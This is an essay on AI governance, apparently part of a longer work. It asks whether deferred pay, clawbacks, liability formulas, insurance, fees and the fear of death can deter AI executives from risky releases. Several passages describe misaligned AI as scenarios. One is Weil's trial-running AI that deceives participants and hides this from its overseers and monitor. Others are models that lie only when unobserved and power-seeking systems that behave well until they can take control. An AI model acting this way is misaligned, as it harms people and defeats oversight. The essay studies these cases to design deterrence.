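Under a clawback, the company pays the executive at once and asks for the money back only if something goes wrong. This seems to avoid the drawback of making her wait for her pay, but several things then have to happen before she loses anything. For example, a chief executive might receive a $1 million bonus for 2026, the year in which she overrode a failed safety test.

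#### A contract that covers the event

Under the SEC's clawback rule, a company must recover an executive's pay only if it has to correct its accounts. It must recover the difference between what she received and what she would have received under the corrected figures. If she got $1 million for reaching a profit target and would have got $600,000 on the corrected profit, she owes $400,000. The amount depends on the size of the accounting error, not on any harm to outsiders.

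The rule also leaves out much of what technology companies pay. A legal briefing on Mondaq noted that it may not cover salary or shares that vest based only on time. Anthropic's RSUs, which depend on continued service and on the stock market listing, might therefore be exempt even if the company had to correct its accounts. Elon Musk's award from SpaceX would probably be covered once the company is listed, because the award depends on market value targets and the rule counts the share price as a financial measure.

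The British bank rules have broader triggers. Banks must try to recover pay if there is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error, or if the bank suffers a material failure of risk management. Overriding a safety test would probably qualify if similar rules applied to AI companies. Banks can recover pay for seven years after awarding it, and can extend this to ten years for their most senior managers if an investigation has begun. If the board awarded the bonus in January 2027 and learned of the test in June 2034, it would be too late to recover the money.

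A British bank can cancel unpaid bonuses if its financial performance falls sharply, but it cannot recover paid bonuses on that ground alone. To recover them, it needs evidence of a mistake or a failure of control. An executive whose reasonable decision ended in disaster could therefore keep the bonuses she had already received.

#### Proof of her part in it

The National Law Review pointed out that the SEC rule does not require proof of fault. This makes the rule easier to apply, because the company only has to recalculate the bonus. A company cannot calculate what an executive's bonus would have been if the AI model had been safe, so somebody has to judge what the executive knew and whether they should have acted differently.

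Under the British rules, banks should consider how senior a person was and how close she was to the failure. A chief executive's responsibility would probably be disputed, because she is the most senior person in the company, but engineers ran the test and a safety committee may have approved the release. A company that survives has the records and staff to settle the dispute. After a catastrophe, governments and victims would have strong reasons to investigate and might still be able to prove her responsibility, but this could take years, and a bankrupt company might have lost its records and staff.

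#### Money that is still there

The SEC rule sets the recoverable amount before tax, so an executive owes the full sum even though she kept only part of it. She may also have spent or given away the part she kept. Courts can sometimes reverse a gift made to keep money from creditors, but a genuine gift to charity many years earlier is much harder to undo. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, which would put that money beyond the reach of most later claims.

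She may also have moved to a competitor. New employers often replace the unvested pay executives lose by leaving, which would let her escape any later penalty from her old company unless a rule prevented it. For British banks, the PRA requires the new employer's contract to allow cuts to the replacement pay if the old employer notifies it that a reduction is due. AI companies often hire from each other, but they have no equivalent rule.

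Pursuing an executive for repayment also costs money. The SEC allows a company to give up if it has made a reasonable attempt and the cost of outside help would exceed the sum it could recover. That exception makes sense for small sums, but it suggests that executives who spend or hide their money may avoid repaying some of it.

The same SEC rules require a company to publicly report sums it has not yet recovered and to name executives who have owed money for 180 days or more. In November 2026, the SEC proposed to scale back clawback disclosures but leave the duty to recover the money unchanged, as Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) explained. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026).

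#### Nobody else paying for her

A penalty does not deter an executive if somebody else pays it, so the SEC forbids companies to reimburse executives for pay they have to return. Executives can still buy insurance against this loss with their own money, although an insurer that understood the risk would charge them for it. Boards usually buy separate insurance for directors and officers who are sued over their management of the company. It can pay for their lawyers and often for a settlement, so a negligence lawsuit may cost them less than the amount claimed.

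Insurance does less to protect her in a catastrophe, because the claims would exceed any policy. The law professor whose case for strict liability came up earlier said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that policies currently top out at around $10 billion. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, calculated that this would cover about 1,000 deaths, and Weil agreed with the order of magnitude.

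#### A working court

If an executive refuses to pay, the company has to sue. Weil pointed out that victims cannot sue after human extinction, or after harm so disruptive that the legal system stops working. He was discussing claims against companies, but claims against executives also depend on the courts. If the company is bankrupt, the claim passes to whoever is winding it up, and any money the executive repays goes to the company's creditors.

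The table follows the clawback through each step.

| Step | Accident that the company survives | Catastrophe | Extinction-level outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract covers the event | If the board wrote a suitable trigger | If the board wrote a suitable trigger | Nobody is left to use the contract |
| Someone shows her part in it | Usually possible | Possible, but slow | Nobody is left to investigate |
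| She still has money | Often | Only what she holds outside the company | Money has no use |
| She bears the loss herself | If no insurer pays for her | Largely, since claims exceed any policy | There is no separate loss to bear |
| A court makes her pay | Yes | Yes, perhaps after years | No court exists |

A catastrophe therefore doesn't make clawback impossible. She could still lose the cash from shares she sold before it happened, which cancelling unvested shares could never take from her. But clawback policies cover pay, and a founder's cash mostly comes from selling shares she has owned since the company began. If the executive with $24 billion had sold $1 billion of her shares, and a special contract let the company recover all the proceeds, her break-even probability would fall only from 9.1% to 8.7%.

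### Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank

Boards rarely take back large sums from executives, but Wells Fargo's did. In September 2016, American authorities fined the bank $185 million because its staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. The board cancelled about $41 million of unvested shares belonging to the chief executive, John Stumpf, and about $19 million belonging to Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network. In April 2017, after an investigation by the independent directors, the board cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's stock options and demanded about $28 million more from Stumpf.

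These sums come to about $135 million, but only the $28 million had already reached an executive. The bank cancelled the rest before the executives could collect it. The effort succeeded under very favourable conditions, because Wells Fargo was solvent, its shares were still valuable, and its directors wanted to show that they had responded to a public scandal. The banking regulator took longer to secure its own penalties. Stumpf agreed to pay $17.5 million in January 2020, and Tolstedt agreed to pay $17 million in 2023.

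Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after losses on long-term bonds led depositors to withdraw their money, and its parent company went bankrupt a week later. By then the executives' unvested shares were practically worthless, so cancelling them would not have punished the executives. Less than two weeks before the failure, the chief executive, Greg Becker, had sold shares worth about $3.6 million.

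The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which protects American depositors and winds up failed banks, first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion. It had no general power to take back the executives' pay. A law passed after the 2008 crisis lets it recover two years of pay from the senior executives responsible for a failure, but only under a special procedure that the government did not use here. In June 2023, a Senate committee approved a bill to fill this gap, but Congress did not pass it before its term ended in January 2025.

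That same month, 22 months after the collapse, the FDIC sued 17 of the bank's former executives and directors for mismanagement. It still had to prove gross negligence or a breach of duty. To cover the $20 billion, the defendants would have to pay nearly $1.2 billion each. Although the suit could never recover most of the loss, it could still deter other bankers if it cost these 17 people a large part of their wealth. But a $20 billion loss is tiny compared with an AI catastrophe, and this one happened while the courts and government were working normally.

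### Pay that the executive never receives

Defenders of deferral can reply that malus, which cancels deferred pay before it is paid out, avoids these difficulties, as Wells Fargo shows. The company does not have to sue to recover the money or search for the executive's assets, because it never paid her. If she disagrees, she has to sue, and the company keeps the money in the meantime.

The British rules add to this advantage. The PRA expects banks to stop all payments to anyone under investigation until the bank has reached a decision. If an investigation begins in the third year, the bank can therefore still cancel whatever was unpaid at that point, even if the investigation ends in the sixth. Banks can also cancel pay from a different year if the pay from the year of the failure has already been paid out. For an accident that the company survives, malus is much better than clawback, and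 an AI company that wanted to punish executives for unsafe decisions would do well to start with malus.

Malus works much less well in a catastrophe. If the company's shares fall from $100 to nothing, the board can cancel her 10,000 unvested shares, but she has already lost the $1 million they were worth. Deferred cash is only slightly different. The company owes it to her, so in a bankruptcy she has to wait with the other creditors. If they receive ten cents for each dollar they are owed, cancelling a $1 million deferred bonus costs her $100,000.

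The board could avoid this by giving the deferred pay to an independent trustee, who would keep it in government bonds and hand it over only if no catastrophe had happened by an agreed date. The bonds would keep their value even if the company failed. The trustee could withhold them without tracing the executive's assets, and the executive would have something to lose beyond her shares. A determined board could do this despite American tax law, which makes it expensive because an executive can generally postpone tax on deferred pay only if the company's creditors can still reach the money.

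A trust like this largely solves the problem of collecting clawbacks after a catastrophe, provided the harm appears before the agreed date, but the executive's losses are still capped. A $1 billion trust would be enormous by the standards of executive pay, yet it would lower the break-even probability of an executive with $24 billion in shares by less than half a percentage point. In an extinction-level outcome, the trust would make no difference, because the bonds would be useless to her whether or not the trustee withheld them.

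## The case for charging executives for warning events

Deferral, clawback and trusts all try to make an executive pay after a catastrophe. Several scholars have proposed charging AI companies earlier, after a warning event. A warning event is a smaller harm or near miss that people survive and that shares causes with a possible catastrophe. After such an event, the courts are open, the company is solvent and its executives still have their money.

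Warning events should also be more common than catastrophes, which makes the necessary penalty much smaller. If an executive gains $1 million a year by neglecting safety, and her neglect adds only one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe, the penalty for a catastrophe must be $10 billion to deter her. If her neglect also adds five percentage points to the yearly chance of a warning event, a penalty of $20 million per event deters her just as well. The care she takes to avoid that penalty should then make a catastrophe less likely too. The idea fails if she can prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one.

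### Hanson's list of conditions

The economist Robin Hanson proposed an early version in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very fast, breaks free of its owners and kills everyone. Hanson expected many near misses, such as a system that tries and fails to hide its plans, for every extreme case, because so many things have to go wrong for foom to happen. If owners had to pay for near misses, and pay more for closer ones, they would also work to avoid the worst case. Hanson worried less about foom than some people did, and he wanted a policy that would cost little if the risk turned out to be low.

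He suggested that the owner of a harmful system should pay

D = (M + H) × F^k

H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose the constants M (above zero) and F (above one). The exponent k is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm: the system improved itself, acted as an agent, worked on a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, had negligent monitors, greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control, or stole property.

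With M at $1 million and F at 3, a system that did $10 million of harm would cost its owner $11 million if none of the conditions contributed, $297 million if three did, and about $72 billion if all eight did. Hanson also wanted strict liability, with compulsory insurance so that owners could pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

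Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability for AI developers, said in his AXRP interview that he understood the list was meant to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but he found the formula fairly arbitrary. It gives every condition the same weight, and many of the conditions are matters of degree. A jury deciding whether a system "sorta kinda" improved itself would still have plenty of discretion.

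### Weil's formula

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed to base the charge on the size of the risk itself. His instrument is punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. When an AI system hurts people in a way that suggests it could have done far worse, the company would pay for the harm it caused and also for the catastrophe it risked. Each plaintiff's share of the punitive damages would be

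S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm for which nobody could ever collect, because it would bankrupt the company, close the courts or kill everyone. The jury takes the estimate that a reasonable person with the company's information would have made when the company trained or released the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total expected harm of the kind that victims can collect for. CP / CT is therefore her share of the collectable harm.
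- EP is an elasticity. It measures how much the precautions that would have prevented her injury would also have reduced the uncollectable risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity for all the collectable harm. EP / EA is above 1 for injuries with an unusually close connection to the catastrophe and below 1 for the others.

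Suppose that a release carried a 2% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, so that N is $100 billion (ignoring the part of the damage that the company could pay). One plaintiff suffered 1% of the collectable harm, and the precautions against her injury do half as much as average to prevent the catastrophe. She receives

$100 billion × 0.01 × 0.5 = $500 million

If every victim sues, the differences in elasticity average out and the company pays $100 billion in all. An executive who owns 1.6% of the company would bear $1.6 billion of that through her shares, without any special clause in her contract.

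The formula gives the company a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the company prevents some small accidents but leaves the catastrophe just as likely, CT falls but N does not, so fewer victims share the same $100 billion. The company saves on compensation but not on punitive damages, unless it eliminates the small accidents entirely. If it halves the risk of catastrophe, it halves the punitive damages, even if the small accidents continue.

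#### A clinical trial that goes wrong

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil imagined an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its human overseers and the AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Dividing that $2 billion among the participants as punitive damages would give each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000. In his longer paper, Weil considered sending part of such awards to an AI safety fund.

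A $2 billion total prices the risk correctly only if the company knew in advance that some accident of this kind would happen. If the chance was 10%, the company expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The formula can correct for this if CT is the harm expected beforehand. A 10% chance of $10 million in harm makes CT $1 million, so each participant suffered a tenth of CT instead of a hundredth and would receive $200 million. The company would then face a 10% chance of paying $20 billion, or $2 billion in expectation. But Weil has also suggested estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, which is easier for a jury but makes the charge too low whenever the warning event was not certain.

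American law does not currently allow such awards. Courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the compensation. In the clinical trial the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts have the power to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness but probably won't, and that a legislature is more likely to act.

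### What a pay contract could copy

Hanson and Weil wrote about damages that companies pay, but a board could apply the same idea to pay. As an illustration, it could put $100 million of the chief executive's pay into government bonds, held by an independent trustee for ten years. An outside panel would grade each warning event against a list that the contract sets out in advance, and the trustee would cut the fund by a fixed percentage:

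| Warning event | Cut to the remaining fund |
|---|---|
| A system harms outsiders by accident | 10% |
| A system harms outsiders after deceiving its overseers or evading their controls | 25% |
| Only luck or outside help prevents a much greater harm | 50% |

One event of the first kind and one of the second would leave her with $67.5 million. Percentage cuts always leave her something to lose, but the same percentage takes less each time. A fixed cut of $20 million would deter her equally for the first five events and then not at all. Either way, the two sides could write any trigger they agreed on into the contract, without waiting for a court to abandon the malice requirement.

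A board could also use debt-like pay. For example, the company could owe an executive $50 million, due in 2036. She would lose the money if the company breached a safety limit, such as by training a system beyond a stated level of capability before outside evaluators had approved the safeguards. She would lose it even if no one was harmed, which is an advantage if the first serious accident might be the catastrophe. But someone has to know where to set the limit, and after one breach she would have none of this pay left to lose.

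Neither sum would matter much to the founder with $24 billion in shares, who stands to gain $2.4 billion from an early release. At a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, the point at which society would want her to stop, her expected gain is still about $2.35 billion. If the release also has a 50% chance of causing a warning event, a penalty of about $4.7 billion for that event would cancel the gain. Debt-like pay that she lost only in a catastrophe would have to be nearly $1.2 trillion to have the same effect. She could pay the smaller penalty, which is a fifth of her holding, but she would have to pledge shares she already owns. If the chance of a warning event were only 5%, the penalty would have to be $47 billion, about twice her wealth.

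### Insurance that a company must buy

Other proposals charge the company without changing the executive's contract. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout argued that developers of the most capable models should be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses". Only the developer would be liable, so victims could not sue the businesses that used its model. He would require developers to insure against this liability, partly to get around the judgment-proof problem. He thought raising the cap much above $200 billion would not make developers more careful, though it might lead them to do less.

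Insurance affects an executive through the premium her company pays. An insurer that sees a 1% chance each year of a $200 billion claim would charge at least $2 billion a year, and an executive who owns 1.6% of the company would bear $32 million of that. She would bear it while still in the job, even if the disaster would happen under her successor. In his later paper on regulation by insurance, Trout made this point about managers with short horizons, but added that insurers also face short-term pressure, since an underwriter can sell a policy now and leave the claims to someone else.

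Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company could not release a model unless an insurer sold it an affordable policy or its investors put up the capital instead. This would constrain even an executive who doesn't believe in the risk, because the insurer's estimate of it would also affect whether the company could release the model.

But mandatory insurance has to come with liability. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Weil and Arnold objected to the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs. An insurer has little reason to charge for harm that its customer cannot be forced to pay for.

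Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability for businesses would duplicate insurance people already have, and that the extra cost could leave potential victims worse off even if it reduced accidents. This objection is serious for ordinary injuries but weaker for catastrophes, because existing policies exclude many of them, which leaves less coverage to duplicate.

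Insurers may not offer enough coverage. The largest coverage on the market is around $20 billion, a tenth of the cap that Trout mentioned. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) proposed filling the gap with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

The nuclear industry provides an example of a more direct effect on executives. American nuclear utilities own a mutual insurer that requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. In one case that Trout cited, a utility's managers ignored the institute's warnings. The institute then took the unusual step of showing the warnings to the utility's board and the nuclear regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. A pay formula likewise tries to penalize executives for ignoring warnings,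 without waiting for a disaster. This is only one case, however, and a strong regulator backed the institute.

### A fee for each training run

A government could also charge for the risk without waiting for an accident. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposed that developers pay a fee for every training run above a certain size. He described this as government insurance, but for extinction the fee would be a tax, since a government could not pay claims either. The money would help fund safety research.

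Experts would regularly be surveyed to estimate the risk and predict what the others will answer. The government would pay more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30% of the experts put a risk at 1 in 1,000 and the group had expected only 10% to do so, those experts would be paid more. The psychologist Drazen Prelec devised this method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, to make honesty the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest. Developers would want to understate the risk, so Trout suggested ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee.

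For the executive with $24 billion in shares, the effect would be large. Her company could pay at most $1.5 trillion of the damage from a $5 trillion catastrophe, so the fee has to cover the other $3.5 trillion. At a 3% chance of catastrophe it comes to

0.03 × $3,500 billion = $105 billion

Her share of the fee is about $1.7 billion, which leaves her a gain of $0.7 billion if all goes well. She also has a 3% chance of losing $24 billion, an expected loss of about $0.7 billion. The fee has therefore lowered her break-even probability from 9% to about 3%, even though it is not in her contract.

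Society's break-even probability is lower still, at 0.2%, because most of the company's $150 billion gain in this example comes at its competitors' expense. Even an accurate charge for harm would not remove the incentive created by that part of the gain.

The fee also has to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Trout criticised the fees that American nuclear operators once paid for government cover because they were based on a plant's maximum power and did not reward other precautions. A fee based only on computing power would have the same fault. In the AXRP interview, Weil contrasted AI with carbon dioxide, which a tax handles well because every tonne does the same damage. Two AI systems of the same size can pose very different risks, and he doubted that anyone could measure the difference before release.

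### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one frontier AI company caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the others would have to cover the remaining damages, with riskier companies paying more. He modelled this on the funds through which American insurers cover the policies of an insolvent competitor.

If one of five equally risky companies, each worth $1.5 trillion, caused $5 trillion of damage, it would pay $1.5 trillion and each of the others would pay $875 billion, or 58% of its value. An executive with $24 billion in one of the other four would lose about $14 billion because of a rival's mistake, which would give her a strong reason to watch her rivals and share safety tools with them. Friedman also expected companies to form a mutual insurer that charged careless members more.

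The rule does not directly affect her own decisions. If her company causes the catastrophe, she loses $24 billion with or without the rule, and her break-even probability remains 9% unless her rivals find a way to restrain her. To address the worry that companies would rely on their rivals' money, Friedman had the rivals pay only after the responsible company had exhausted its own. This stops her company from shifting costs it could have borne, but it does not increase what she can lose.

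Five such companies could pay at most $7.5 trillion, and probably much less, because a catastrophe would reduce the value of all five. Friedman cited an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. His proposal therefore raises the limit on what victims can collect but doesn't remove it. Its main contribution is to give well-informed outsiders a reason to act on a company's warning events.

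### Preventing the warning but not the danger

An executive can avoid these charges by making her company's systems safer or by concealing accidents. If an event would cost her $20 million and a concealed one has a 25% chance of coming to light, the penalty for concealment has to be at least $80 million to deter her. A sensible contract would therefore charge much less for events that the company reports promptly and pay outside evaluators to look for the rest. Insurers may not help much with this. Trout acknowledged cases in which insurers encouraged customers to hide information or go through box-ticking exercises.

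Harm to outsiders is harder to hide than a near miss in the company's own computers. Weil's damages require an injured plaintiff, so they largely avoid the problem of concealment, but they don't cover near misses that hurt nobody. A pay formula could catch danger earlier by counting near misses and failed safety tests, but an executive could then protect her pay by running fewer tests, unless outsiders decided which tests to run.

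Weil told AXRP he worried that companies would "iron out" the accidents people can sue over without solving the underlying problem. For example, a company might train a model until it stopped telling detectable lies, and end up with a model that lied only when nobody was checking. The staff might sincerely believe they had fixed the problem, so this might not leave the evidence that concealment does. The elasticity term is meant to discourage such superficial fixes, but it has no effect if the visible accidents stop altogether, because then nobody sues.

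*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on the insurance market, found that incidents per unit of use seemed to be falling, while the largest possible loss from a single incident seemed to be rising. A formula based only on the number of events, like the percentage cuts to the trust fund, could then reward an executive while the danger grew. Weil's formula would do better, because N would rise even as accidents became rarer.

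### Putting a number on N

A jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Trout expected the results to be improvised and erratic, and he thought companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in preventing harm. Weil proposes listing the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, evaluators would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it, the chance that it would do it if it is capable, and the harm that would follow. Multiplying these three figures for each item and adding the results gives a minimum for N, because the list will be incomplete.

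Weil answered the general objection by saying that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, even if nobody states it. A regulator has to guess before release, while a jury makes its estimate knowing how the system failed. That comparison seems right, but it does not show that a jury's figure would be accurate enough to set a charge of billions of dollars.

He also argued that juries can be inaccurate as long as they are not biased, because companies respond to the average award they expect. This holds only if the company can pay the high awards. If the correct charge is $500 million and juries are equally likely to award $50 million or $950 million, the average is correct. But a company that can pay only $600 million would pay $325 million on average. An executive's trust fund could pay far less than a company could, so this problem would be worse for a pay formula.

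The same limit applies when N is accurate but very large. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, not counting future generations.

| Chance that a release causes extinction | N |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $80 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion |

A $1.5 trillion company could not pay the charge for any extinction risk above about 1 in 50,000. So the people who fear extinction most would set charges that no company could pay, and the judgment-proof problem would return.

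A charge that bankrupts the company can still deter an early release. If any warning event would make the executive's shares worthless, she loses money on average by releasing early whenever the chance of such an event is above 9%, however unlikely extinction is. But the charge gives her no reason to reduce the risk of extinction from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, because she would lose everything in either case.

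### Dangers that give no warning

Weil has acknowledged that his proposal works badly if warning events are unlikely. A power-seeking system that understood its situation might behave well until it was strong enough to take power. If an executive thought a warning event had a 1% chance of happening and would wipe out her $24 billion, her expected loss would be $240 million, and she would still gain from the early release.

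In the AXRP interview, Weil gave two reasons for optimism. First, a developer cannot be sure which kind of system it has built, and if one system gives no warning, a slightly different one might. Second, some misaligned systems would have narrow goals and would not try to avoid getting caught. AI systems caused survivable incidents in 2026, so at least some failures come with warnings. Weil also said that companies only have to expect that warning events are likely, and that ideally they would be so careful that none happened. But that argument relies on the executive's own beliefs, and an overconfident founder may expect no accidents of any size.

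Fees and compulsory insurance are more useful here, because the company pays before anything has gone wrong. Weil recommended the insurance partly for this reason. But somebody still has to estimate the risk of a kind of failure that has left no evidence, and an insurer with no past claims to study could easily set the premium too low.

### Who applies the formula

A pay formula is meant to leave the board little choice, but someone still has to decide whether an event counts as one on the list. Directors chosen by the founder may decide that a break-in was a software bug, or change the list the following year. An outside panel and an independent trustee would help, provided the contract stopped the board from replacing them or amending the terms without their consent. Anthropic's board is more independent than the boards of most founder-led companies because the Long-Term Benefit Trust chose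 a majority of its directors.

Damages, premiums and fees do not depend on the board's willingness to punish anyone, but they do need a legislature to act, and lawmakers are hearing opposite requests. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model state law that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Three months earlier, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill covers harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, which the largest AI companies could afford to pay for.

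## The case that executives already risk their lives and names

Every charge considered so far takes money from the executive or her company, but she could also lose her life or her reputation. If an AI system kills everyone, she dies too, along with her children and her friends. If it kills a million people and she survives, the world will remember her for it, and her fortune could not restore her reputation. No insurer can compensate her for either loss, and her company's bankruptcy would not shield her from them. On this view, a board does not need deferred bonuses to make her want to avoid catastrophe, because she already wants to stay alive.

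Fear of death can deter an executive mainly from risking extinction. The $5 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example killed 500,000 people, or one person in 16,000. If the victims were a random sample of humanity, a 5% chance of that catastrophe would give the executive a one in 320,000 chance of dying, and rich people can often protect themselves better than most. In a disaster of that size, the main personal risk she faces is to her reputation.

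### One death among eight billion

Weil himself pointed out in his AXRP interview that anyone who destroys the world also dies, but he said people do not feel this as much as the deaths of eight billion others and the loss of all future civilization. He wanted AI companies to be as cautious as if they owned the world and would lose its whole value by destroying it.

He is right that her loss is tiny next to the world's, but that alone doesn't make her reckless. The plant manager bore only 1% of the damage from an explosion, and he still chose correctly because he received only 1% of the savings. An executive who bears one eight-billionth of the deaths would also choose correctly if she received one eight-billionth of the benefits. Her share of the early release, which was worth $10 billion to society, would be $1.25. If she valued her life at $10 million, she would risk it for $1.25 only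 if the chance of extinction was below 1 in 8 million. Society has the same break-even probability, since it stands to gain $10 billion or lose $80 quadrillion.

So a completely selfish executive could make the right decision about extinction if she shared the public's trade-off. In the example she doesn't, because she gains $2.4 billion instead of $1.25.

### What a selfish person would accept

AI as a whole could bring much larger benefits than one early release. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. In the simplest version of his model, everyone gains and loses alike, so the number of people cancels out and the best choice for society is also best for each selfish person.

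Jones put the value of a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. Suppose that each year of running the AI permanently adds 10% to everyone's consumption and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Measured in years of consumption, the gain is 0.10 and the expected loss is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, so running the AI is worthwhile. At a 2% chance, the expected loss is 0.12, which exceeds the gain, so society should never switch it on.

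As people get richer, they have more to live for and need extra money less, so the value of a year of life rises. In the 1% case, society should stop once that value has risen from six years of consumption to ten. How soon this happens depends on risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, consumption must first grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. With twice that risk aversion, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%.

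Jones also calculated the largest one-off risk worth taking for a permanent improvement, starting from an economy growing at 2% a year and a life expectancy of 100 years.

| Attitude to risk | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and a life expectancy of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to logarithmic | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Twice as risk-averse | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Three times as risk-averse | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

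Unlimited consumption justifies so little risk in the lower rows because satisfaction there has a ceiling. In the middle row, an average American already has six-sevenths of the satisfaction that money can ever bring. Unlimited wealth could add only the last seventh, and ordinary growth would deliver part of that anyway, which is why the cut-off is 7.1% and not 14%. Longer life has no such ceiling. It offsets the risk of death directly, so even very cautious people might accept a one-in-four chance of extinction to double their lifespan. (These cut-offs also count people born later, at a discount, so those for a purely selfish person would differ somewhat.)

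The figures in the last column are for a choice between having the technology and never having it, but an executive usually decides whether to release a model now or later. If AI would cut the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, delaying it a year would leave each person's chance of dying that year half a percentage point higher. On those numbers, nobody should accept more than about 0.5% of additional extinction risk to get the cures a year sooner. Jones noted that it may be best to wait while safety work can still reduce the risk.

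*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), his later paper, gives more support to the view that self-interest is enough. It calculates that at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head in the United States. In its main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction and spending can remove up to half of it. A population that cared nothing for future generations should then spend 15.8% of its income on safety every year for ten years. A private citizen who spent that share of her own income would hardly change the risk, but the head of a leading AI company can change it, so fear of death should affect the executive's decisions more than almost anyone else's.

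Even an executive who makes the same trade-off as the public might take too much risk. In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces the same odds either way. He acknowledged that many people consider extinction worse. A selfish executive has no reason to agree with them, since she cares only about her own odds.

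### An executive who gains more than the public does

Jones observed that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble with their lives, because extra money does so little for them. This helps the own-death argument, and his formulas can show how much. Suppose that the executive with $24 billion spends 4% of it a year, which is 24,000 times what an average American consumes. With logarithmic utility, her satisfaction with life is 6 + ln(24,000), or about 16.09, and a 10% gain from the early release adds 0.095. If the alternative is death, she breaks even at

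p = 0.095 / (16.09 + 0.095) ≈ 0.6%

Adding the prospect of her own death to the fear of ruin halves the executive's break-even probability, from 1.2% to 0.6%. That is still about 47,000 times society's figure of 1 in 8 million. If she valued the lives of 20 relatives and friends as highly as her own, her break-even probability would fall to about 0.03%, still more than 2,000 times society's figure.

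With twice the risk aversion, she would refuse the release unless the risk was below about 1 in 1.8 million, because she already has nearly all the satisfaction money can bring. That threshold is only four or five times society's figure, so for someone with these preferences, fear of death would deter her almost as much as society would want, which pay cannot do. But few billionaires behave as if they had these preferences, which imply that she would also give up about $3.5 billion, a seventh of her fortune, to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, roughly the risk of a few hours' driving.

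The calculation also assumes that she wants money only to spend it. Someone with $24 billion who still works long hours probably wants something else, such as power, or a place in history. If succeeding would make her life better by a fraction g, she breaks even when

p = g / (1 + g)

An executive who thought that being first would make her life 5% better would therefore accept a 4.8% chance of dying for it. The formula leaves out the other eight billion deaths, so she would accept the same risk if only she could die. No contract could add to what she loses by dying, but that loss can still be far too small to make her decide as society would.

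### What the chief executives say the risk is

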